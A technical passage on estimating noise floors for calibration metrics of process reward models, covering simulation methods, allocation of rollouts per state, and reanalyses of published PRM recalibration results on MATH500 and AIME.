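Some measures have no convenient formula for their noise. One is *multicalibration error*, the largest calibration gap in any score bin of any subgroup, weighted by the share of cases in that bin and subgroup. Dai and colleagues measured it on their generated cases, using ten bins and about fifty subgroups. Even the exact probabilities, whose true error is zero, had a positive measured error at every sample size they tried.

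An evaluator can estimate the noise floor of a measure like this by simulation. They keep the PRM's score v for each state and draw an artificial number of successes from a binomial distribution with K trials and success probability v. They then compute the metric on these artificial labels, with the same bins and weights, and repeat the draw and the computation a thousand times. The average of the thousand values is the floor, and the real result can be called significant if it exceeds the 95th percentile.

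This procedure assumes that v = p for every state. That is the right null hypothesis for testing whether the scores are accurate for each state, but it is too strict for testing whether they are calibrated on average. Suppose a model gives every state 0.5, and half of the states always succeed while half never do. The model is calibrated, and the real labels are all 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The artificial labels have a standard deviation of only 0.177 at K = 8, so the simulation understates the spread by a factor of 2.8. In a test of the average label against 0.5, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent would become about 49 percent, however many states the dataset has.

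For the coarse PRM from earlier sections, with 500 states, ten bins and 8 rollouts, the binomial simulation gives a binned ECE of about 0.019, but the true floor is 0.030. An evaluator who measured 0.030 could easily conclude that this calibrated PRM is miscalibrated.

A *beta-binomial* simulation allows states with the same score to have different success probabilities. For each state it first draws p from a beta distribution with mean v, then draws the successes from a binomial distribution with that p. The variance of the labels at score v becomes

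v(1 − v)/K × (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two rollouts from the same state, given its score. If ρ = 0, all states with score v have p = v and the binomial simulation is correct. If ρ = 1, every state either always succeeds or never does. The two parameters of the beta distribution are v(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − v)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The evaluator can estimate ρ from the labels. The average of label × (1 − label) × K/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of w. If m is the mean label in a state's bin, then

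ρ ≈ 1 − w / (average of m(1 − m)).

For the coarse PRM, ρ is about 0.23. Using m instead of v matters if the PRM is overconfident, because scores that are too close to 0 or 1 make v(1 − v) too small.

The beta shape is an assumption, though not an unusual one. Yang and colleagues describe a method that uses a beta distribution for success rates across a dataset to predict how often at least one of many attempts will succeed. A binned ECE with dozens of states per bin depends mainly on the variance, so the exact shape hardly affects it. The shape matters more for a metric that takes the absolute value state by state.

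Using the observed labels as the success probabilities in the simulation, instead of a beta distribution, would count the rollout noise twice, because the labels are more spread out than the probabilities behind them. Dai and colleagues measured the difference on simulated companies that might default. They grouped companies by a model's score and drew two outcomes for each company. In each group, they compared the distribution of the observed fractions (0, 1/2 or 1) with two targets, using the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

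The distribution of observed fractions was only 0.017 from the one that two outcomes per company should produce, but 0.144 from the distribution of true default probabilities. In the simplest case, where every true probability is 1/2, two outcomes give fractions of 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average distance from the true probability is 1/4. Eight outcomes per company reduce that distance to 0.137, but adding more companies doesn't reduce it.

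Both simulations treat states as independent. If a dataset has several prefixes per question, the random-sign method from the previous section is safer because it keeps each question's prefixes together.

### A second set of rollouts as the predictor

An evaluator who can run another set of rollouts can estimate the noise floor without assuming anything about the scores. The evaluator samples 16 rollouts per state, uses eight for the label, and treats the success rate of the other eight as a model's score. Each set has noise w/8, so the average squared difference between the two success rates should be w/4, or 0.042 for evenly spread success probabilities, and half of that is the noise floor.

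The result should agree with the average of label × (1 − label)/(K − 1) from either set. If the difference between the sets is too large, something probably changed between them, such as the sampling temperature or the version of the verifier. If it is too small, the rollouts may not be independent. For example, the difference would be zero if a cache returned the same eight answers for both sets.

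The comparison also puts a PRM's accuracy into practical terms. A success rate from M rollouts has an average squared error of w/M. A PRM with a corrected per-state error of e is therefore as accurate as

M = w/e

rollouts. The coarse PRM has an error of 0.05 and w = 1/6, so its score is worth about three rollouts. Whether that is good depends on the cost, since computing a score usually takes much less time than finishing three solutions.

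The same benchmark is misleading for calibration error. The success rate of eight rollouts is overconfident at both ends because of regression to the mean, and its ECE is 0.056 in the earlier example of evenly spread success probabilities. A PRM with an ECE of 0.03 would be better calibrated by this measure but could still be far less accurate for individual states.

### How many rollouts per state

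For a binned error, the variance of a bin's gap is (t + w/K)/n, where n is the number of states in the bin. Suppose the evaluator can afford R rollouts in total and each state is free. There are then R/K states, and the variance is proportional to

(t + w/K) × K/R = (tK + w)/R.

This is lowest at K = 1. Another rollout from the same state reduces only w/K, whereas a rollout from a new state also averages out the differences between states. The choice of K matters unless t = 0.

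States are rarely free. Somebody has to find a question with a verified answer, and the policy has to write the partial solution. Let c be the cost of preparing one state, measured in rollouts. A budget of R now pays for R/(c + K) states, and the variance is proportional to

(t + w/K)(c + K)/R = (tc + w + tK + cw/K)/R.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. Setting the derivative t − cw/K² to zero gives

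best K = √(c × w/t),

or one rollout if the formula gives less than one. The table applies this to the coarse PRM (w = 1/6, t = 0.05) with ten bins and a budget of 9,000 rollouts.

| Rollouts per state | ECE floor if states are free | ECE floor if a state costs 10 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
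| 100 | 0.060 | 0.063 |

If preparing a state uses as much of the budget as 10 rollouts, the formula gives 5.8 rollouts per state. Anything from 3 to 16 does nearly as well, so rough estimates of w and t are good enough. Both can be estimated from a small pilot with at least two rollouts per state. The estimate of w comes from the labels as above, and t is the variance, within a bin, of the difference between score and label, minus w/K. In the earlier bin of 50 states, w was about 0.22 and t about 0.023, so with the same preparation per state the best K would be about 10.

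For prefixes, c can be very small. If the solutions in Park and colleagues' dataset have ten steps each, one generated solution provides ten prefixes, so c is 0.1, not counting the effort of obtaining the questions. One rollout per prefix instead of eight would be enough to measure binned ECE alone, and the same amount of generation could then cover about seven times as many questions.

Per-state error needs at least two rollouts per state, and often more. Rollout noise and the spread of the squared errors both limit the precision of the average. For a perfect PRM the errors have no spread, and only the rollout noise counts. With success probabilities spread evenly, the variance of the average corrected error is

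1 / (15 × R × (K − 1)),

where R is again the total number of rollouts and states are free. At R = 4,000, the standard deviation is 0.0041 with two rollouts per state and 0.0015 with eight, so here it pays to have fewer states and more rollouts from each. For the coarse PRM the errors themselves vary between states, which limits this advantage. If they are roughly normally distributed, the best K is about 5.

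Two rollouts per state are a reasonable compromise when new states are easy to obtain. For the coarse PRM, they raise the floor of binned ECE by only 11 percent compared with single rollouts on the same budget. They also let the evaluator correct the per-state error and estimate w, which is impossible with one rollout per state.

Survey researchers face a similar choice between recruiting more people and asking each person more questions. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) works through how to spend an extra $5,000 on one or the other. In its cost formula, unlike the one for rollouts, adding a question has a fixed price regardless of the number of respondents. The paper also cautions that the value of extra measures depends on their validity and reliability. For rollouts, the corresponding step may be to check the verifier by hand, because if it rejects correct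 answers, no split of the budget between states and rollouts will reveal the error.

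## What published measurements show once label noise is counted

Papers on PRM calibration rarely report a noise floor, but readers can often calculate an upper limit on it from the Brier score reported with the ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label. Within each bin, this average equals the squared gap plus the variance σ² of the differences around that gap. Across all bins, the average squared gap is at least ECE², so the average σ² is at most Brier − ECE².

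The correlation between prefixes of one question is usually unknown. The most pessimistic assumption is that all the prefixes of a question err together, so that each question counts as a single state. With Q questions and B bins, the usual formula for a calibrated model then gives

floor ≤ 0.8 × √( (Brier − ECE²) × B / Q ).

This holds for bins of any size, as long as the questions contribute similar numbers of prefixes.

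### The overconfidence is real

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on solutions by six language models, with 8 rollouts from every prefix. For each language model, they also recalibrated the PRM by retraining a small part of it on 500 questions from the MATH training set. The table shows the ECE on the 500 questions of MATH500 and on 60 AIME questions, before and after recalibration. The limits in brackets are recalculated with the formula above, assuming ten bins, and do not appear in the paper.

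| Language model | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 (0.046) | 0.094 (0.028) | 0.236 (0.121) | 0.004 (0.017) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 (0.043) | 0.152 (0.035) | 0.284 (0.125) | 0.078 (0.061) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 (0.041) | 0.141 (0.037) | 0.401 (0.134) | 0.087 (0.083) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 (0.034) | 0.086 (0.031) | 0.355 (0.132) | 0.098 (0.081) |
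| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 (0.043) | 0.091 (0.032) | 0.476 (0.129) | 0.076 (0.088) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 (0.042) | 0.086 (0.031) | 0.508 (0.129) | 0.069 (0.083) |

Before recalibration, every ECE is well above its limit, even on AIME, which has only 60 questions. Using twenty bins would raise the limits by about 40 percent but wouldn't change this conclusion. Nearly all of the squared error on AIME also comes from overestimates (0.402 out of 0.414 for R1-Qwen-7B, for example), a pattern that label noise can't produce.

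Results from adaptive sampling budgets support the same conclusion and don't depend on binning. When the original PRM set the number of attempts for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, accuracy was 22.8 percent, barely above the 22.6 percent for a single attempt. The recalibrated PRM allowed an average of about 41 attempts per question and reached 46.2 percent, close to the 47.6 percent from always making 64 attempts.

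### How much the recalibration achieved

For all six models, the improvement on AIME is also too large to be noise. The remaining error is harder to interpret, because the values in the last column are close to their limits and three are below them. The limits are pessimistic, though. A typical solution has 20 or more steps, according to Park and colleagues, so 60 questions with 8 solutions each give roughly 9,600 prefixes. If these were independent, the floor for most of the models would be about 0.006 instead of 0.08. The published figures don't show where the true floor lies between these two values, so a remaining ECE of 0.07 on AIME could be mostly miscalibration or mostly noise.

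The smallest ECE in the table, 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B, is particularly weak evidence of good calibration. That model solves only 0.42 percent of AIME attempts, so a PRM that scored every prefix at zero would also have an ECE of about 0.004.

On MATH500, the errors after recalibration are still two to four times their limits, so some real error remains. But some of the changes are small. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the ECE fell by 0.0117, from 0.0981 to 0.0864. If the PRM overestimates in every bin, the ECE is the mean score minus the mean label, and with 500 questions its standard error could be as large as 0.0135, which is more than the drop.

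Since both versions of the PRM can be scored on the same questions and labels, part of the sampling error cancels in the difference. An evaluator could measure how much by resampling whole questions, recomputing both ECEs each time, and looking at the spread of the difference. Without this check, it is unclear whether 0.0117 is a real improvement in calibration. The model's Brier score fell from 0.101 to 0.082. This is better evidence of progress because label noise does not bias differences in Brier score when both versions are scored on the same labels.

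Park and colleagues also don't state how many bins they used or what type. ECE and ACE match on MATH500 before recalibration, which suggests bins with equal numbers of prefixes. But if those bins were recomputed for each set of scores, the two measures would match everywhere, and they differ after recalibration and on AIME. One possible explanation is that Park and colleagues set the bin edges using the original PRM's scores on MATH500 and kept those edges for everything else. Some bins could then be nearly empty in the other columns, which would explain why the two measures differ there.

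Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning did worse than the retrained PRM, especially on AIME. They correct a score of 0.9 by the same amount whether the problem is a school exercise or a competition problem. The retrained PRM takes the question as input, so it can adjust the two scores differently, which reduces grouping loss as well as miscalibration.

### A median scored by a test of means

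The recalibrated PRM estimates the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability for each prefix. Park and colleagues used the median as the score when they computed calibration errors. But ECE compares the average score with the average label, and the median of a skewed distribution is not its average.

Suppose the PRM cannot distinguish the states in some group, and the success probability is 0.9 in 60 percent of them and 0.2 in the other 40 percent. The mean is 0.62 but the median is 0.9, so a PRM that gave the exact median would have a calibration error of 0.28 on this group, even with unlimited states and rollouts. The effect is smaller when the skew is milder. For example, if success probabilities have the density 4p³, which rises steeply towards 1, the mean is 0.80 and the median is 0.84.

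The training objective causes this. For a predicted quantile r at level β, the *pinball loss* is

β × (label − r) if the label is above r, and (1 − β) × (r − label) if it is below.

At β = 0.5, this loss is half the absolute difference between prediction and label, so the prediction that minimises it is the median label rather than the mean, which minimises squared error.

The direction of the error depends on the skew. When most attempts succeed and a few states are hopeless, the median is above the mean and the PRM looks overconfident. When most attempts fail, the median is below the mean. The results for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME fit the second case, since overestimates contribute only 0.0005 of the Brier score of 0.0029 after recalibration.

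The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the remaining error on MATH500 comes from using the median. A median can differ from the mean by up to one standard deviation. The Brier scores are consistent with standard deviations of around 0.3 here, so the median could in principle account for all the errors of 0.09 to 0.15. Training a fourth output with squared error would show how much the median contributes and would take almost no extra compute.

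### Quantiles of labels are wider than quantiles of p

The PRM learns the outer percentiles from rollout labels, so they describe the spread of the labels, which includes rollout noise. For a state with p = 0.7 and 8 rollouts, the 10th percentile of the label is 0.5 and the 90th is 0.875. A PRM that has learned these percentiles perfectly would output this wide range even if it could determine p exactly.

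This affects sampling budgets because Park and colleagues set them from the 10th percentile, as a cautious estimate of p. A state with p = 0.7 needs 4 attempts for a 99 percent chance of at least one success, but it gets 7 if its 10th percentile is 0.5. The excess is larger on harder problems. At p = 0.25, all eight rollouts fail slightly more than 10 percent of the time (0.75⁸ = 0.1001), so the 10th percentile of the label is zero. The rule then assigns the maximum of 64 attempts to a state that needs 17.

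Label noise usually makes the 10th percentile too low, which wastes compute but doesn't reduce accuracy. It can also make it too high. Suppose 12 percent of the states in a group have p = 0.3 and the rest always succeed. The 10th percentile of p is 0.3, but the 10th percentile of the 8-rollout labels is 0.5, because some of the p = 0.3 states succeed in at least half of their 8 rollouts by chance. The paper also proves a minimum success rate for this method, and one step of the proof assumes that about 90 percent of states have a p at or above the predicted 10th percentile. That step can fail with noisy labels. In this example, only 88 percent of the states have a p of at least 0.5. The method still reaches the guaranteed success rate here, because a score of 0.5 gives 7 attempts, and even at p = 0.3 at least one of them succeeds 92 percent of the time.

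More rollouts narrow the range, but slowly. At p = 0.7 with 100 rollouts, the 10th percentile of the label is still about 0.64.

### Recalibration by optimal transport

Ma and colleagues replace the three fixed percentiles with the quantile function, a curve that gives the value at every percentile. Their method uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. In one dimension, the optimal map is the quantile function. Their networks take the PRM's internal activations as input and learn this function for each prefix. The curve never falls by construction, whereas percentiles fitted separately can cross, so that the 60th ends up below the 50th.

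The training data are the prefixes and 8-rollout labels that Park and colleagues released, so the fitted curve again describes those labels. For ECE, the paper uses 12 equal-width bins, and the score is the mean of each curve, approximated from 11 levels.

With the Qwen PRM, the optimal-transport method reduced ECE by 70 percent on MATH questions and by 52 percent on AIME, averaged over the six language models. A quantile-regression baseline reduced it by 47 and 25 percent. The baseline used its median as the score, which led to the mismatch described above. The optimal-transport method didn't have this mismatch. The baseline also has 11 levels, so averaging them in the same way would give it a mean. Until someone makes that comparison, it's unclear whether part of the advantage comes from the choice of score.

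The baseline also differs from the method it represents in that it fits one linear layer to stored activations, while Park and colleagues adjusted weights inside the PRM. The table compares the two papers for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, with the same PRM.

| Scores | ECE, Park and colleagues | ECE, Ma and colleagues | Brier, Park and colleagues | Brier, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 0.508 | 0.770 | 0.414 | 0.716 |
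| Quantile regression | 0.069 | 0.433 | 0.069 | 0.301 |
| Optimal transport | – | 0.423 | – | 0.295 |

The first row should be nearly identical in both papers, because it describes the same unmodified PRM and the same published labels. Different bins could change the ECE but not the Brier score, which doesn't use bins. Rollout noise adds at most 0.031 to a Brier score at K = 8, a tenth of the discrepancy. The papers must therefore have used different scores, used different prefixes or weighted the prefixes differently. Ma and colleagues also count 90 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, while Park and colleagues count 60, 30 from each year. Until somebody traces the discrepancy, we can learn little by comparing ECEs across the two papers.

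The limits from the start of this section still help interpret results within the second paper. On AIME, with 60 questions and 12 bins, all six ECEs after optimal transport are at least 2.4 times their limit, so the PRM remains miscalibrated there. On the MATH questions, the two lowest ECEs are 0.028 for Qwen-2.5-7B (limit 0.036) and 0.031 for R1-Qwen-7B (limit 0.043), which noise alone might explain. These two values are also hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues computed them on all 500 questions, 80 percent of which they had used to train the method. On the 100 held-out questions, the limit for Qwen-2.5-7B would be about 0.08, too high to confirm good calibration.

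The method did badly with an older PRM, Math-Shepherd, whose ECE on AIME rose by 48 percent on average. For R1-Qwen-7B it rose from 0.220 to 0.550, far more than noise could explain. Ma and colleagues say their method depends on how well the original PRM ranks solutions and is sensitive to differences between the training and test problems.

They also report the pinball loss averaged over 11 levels. This loss can be lower for a model that reproduces the rollout noise than for one that predicts p exactly. For a state with p = 0.5 and 8 rollouts, a model that gives exactly 0.5 at every level has an average loss of 0.068, while a model that gives the percentiles of the noisy label has a loss of 0.044. The ranking of models would therefore depend on K.

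### A hundred rollouts per question

Label noise has almost no effect with 100 rollouts per question. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from three language models on seven datasets of 90 to 1,319 test questions each. Their main measure is the squared error for each question, which requires no binning.

One of their experiments on MATH500 incidentally measures w, the within-state noise, by using the correctness of a single answer to predict the success rate. The average squared error of this prediction is w, which was 0.035 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.054 for Qwen3-8B and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b. With 100 rollouts, the noise floor is w/100, or at most 0.0005. The lowest error they report on this dataset is 0.0186, so noise accounts for under 3 percent of any error they report on it. With 8 rollouts, it would account for up to a sixth.

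A small error can still be misleading when nearly every question is easy, because a constant forecast also has a small error. If a model's average success rate is m, a constant forecast of m has a squared error of m(1 − m) − w. The table's third column is recalculated from the published figures with this formula, and the other columns are as published. The probe is the small model that reads the language model's activations.

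| Language model | Average success on MATH500 | Constant forecast | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.901 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.830 | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.047 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.957 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.022 |

The errors for gpt-oss-20b are the lowest in the table, but a constant prediction would do just as well. The probe's errors are larger for the other two models, but much smaller than a constant's would be. Error alone does not show how useful an estimate is. In a test that divided a fixed number of attempts among the MATH500 questions, using gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence worked better than giving every question the same number of attempts.

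The same caution applies when the success rate is very low. Qwen3-8B answers 3.1 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, so always predicting 0.031 would give an error of at most 0.0300. The probe's error is slightly higher, at 0.0306.

Yang and colleagues used a subsampling test to check that 100 rollouts were enough. The test kept the same questions throughout, so it shows how the results would vary with new rollouts but not with new questions. On their AIME test set of 90 questions, isotonic regression lowered the mean squared error of gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence from 0.0581 to 0.0545. Because squared errors lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of either figure could be as high as 0.025, though the difference between them is probably more precise because both were measured on the same questions. More rollouts would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 90 questions.

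In their experiments, sampling temperature was a larger source of error than rollout noise. When they lowered the temperature of gpt-oss-20b from 1.0 to 0.25, its average success rate on TriviaQA barely changed, from 65.1 to 65.7 percent. But the mean squared change in the success rates of individual questions was 0.021. Rollout noise in two sets of 100 answers can explain at most 0.005 of that. The remaining 0.016 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.13 per question, as much as the worst-case noise from 16 rollouts. The earlier Bayesian-belief study, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, used 16 rollouts for its calibration labels. With that many rollouts, labels from the wrong temperature could therefore add as much error as the limited number of rollouts.

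### Reward models with a single outcome per attempt

A reward model that judges finished solutions, such as completed software patches, has only one verified outcome per attempt. No steps remain to roll out, so if the tests always give the same result, the solution's success probability is exactly 0 or 1. Similarly, Yang and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence in a finished answer is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

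Rollout noise is then zero, so running the tests again adds no information. All the variation in the labels comes from differences between states, and if the model is calibrated, the labels of states scored v have variance v(1 − v). Binned ECE has the same floor as with one rollout per prefix, about 0.045 for 500 independent attempts with evenly spread scores and ten bins. Only more attempts lower this floor, and if many attempts address the same software problem, the added attempts must cover more problems. The per-state error needs no noise correction, because each label is the state's true value.

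An ECE for finished solutions therefore also measures something different from an ECE for prefixes. A reward model could be well calibrated on finished patches and still predict poorly whether a half-written one will succeed.

### What the studies report

Park and colleagues have published their questions, prefixes and estimated success rates, so anyone who can run the PRM could compute the missing intervals and floors without new rollouts. The table lists what the three papers themselves provide.

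| | Park and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per state | 8 | 8 (same labels) | 100 |
| Bins | not stated | 12, equal width | none for the main measure |
| Score tested | median | mean for optimal transport, median for the baseline | one stated or predicted probability |
| Correction for label noise | none | none | derived for squared error, with proof that rankings stay the same |
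| Intervals | 95 percent, for Brier scores; resampling by question not stated | none for calibration errors | over rollouts, with questions fixed |
| Noise floor for ECE | none | none | none for the main measure, which is not ECE |
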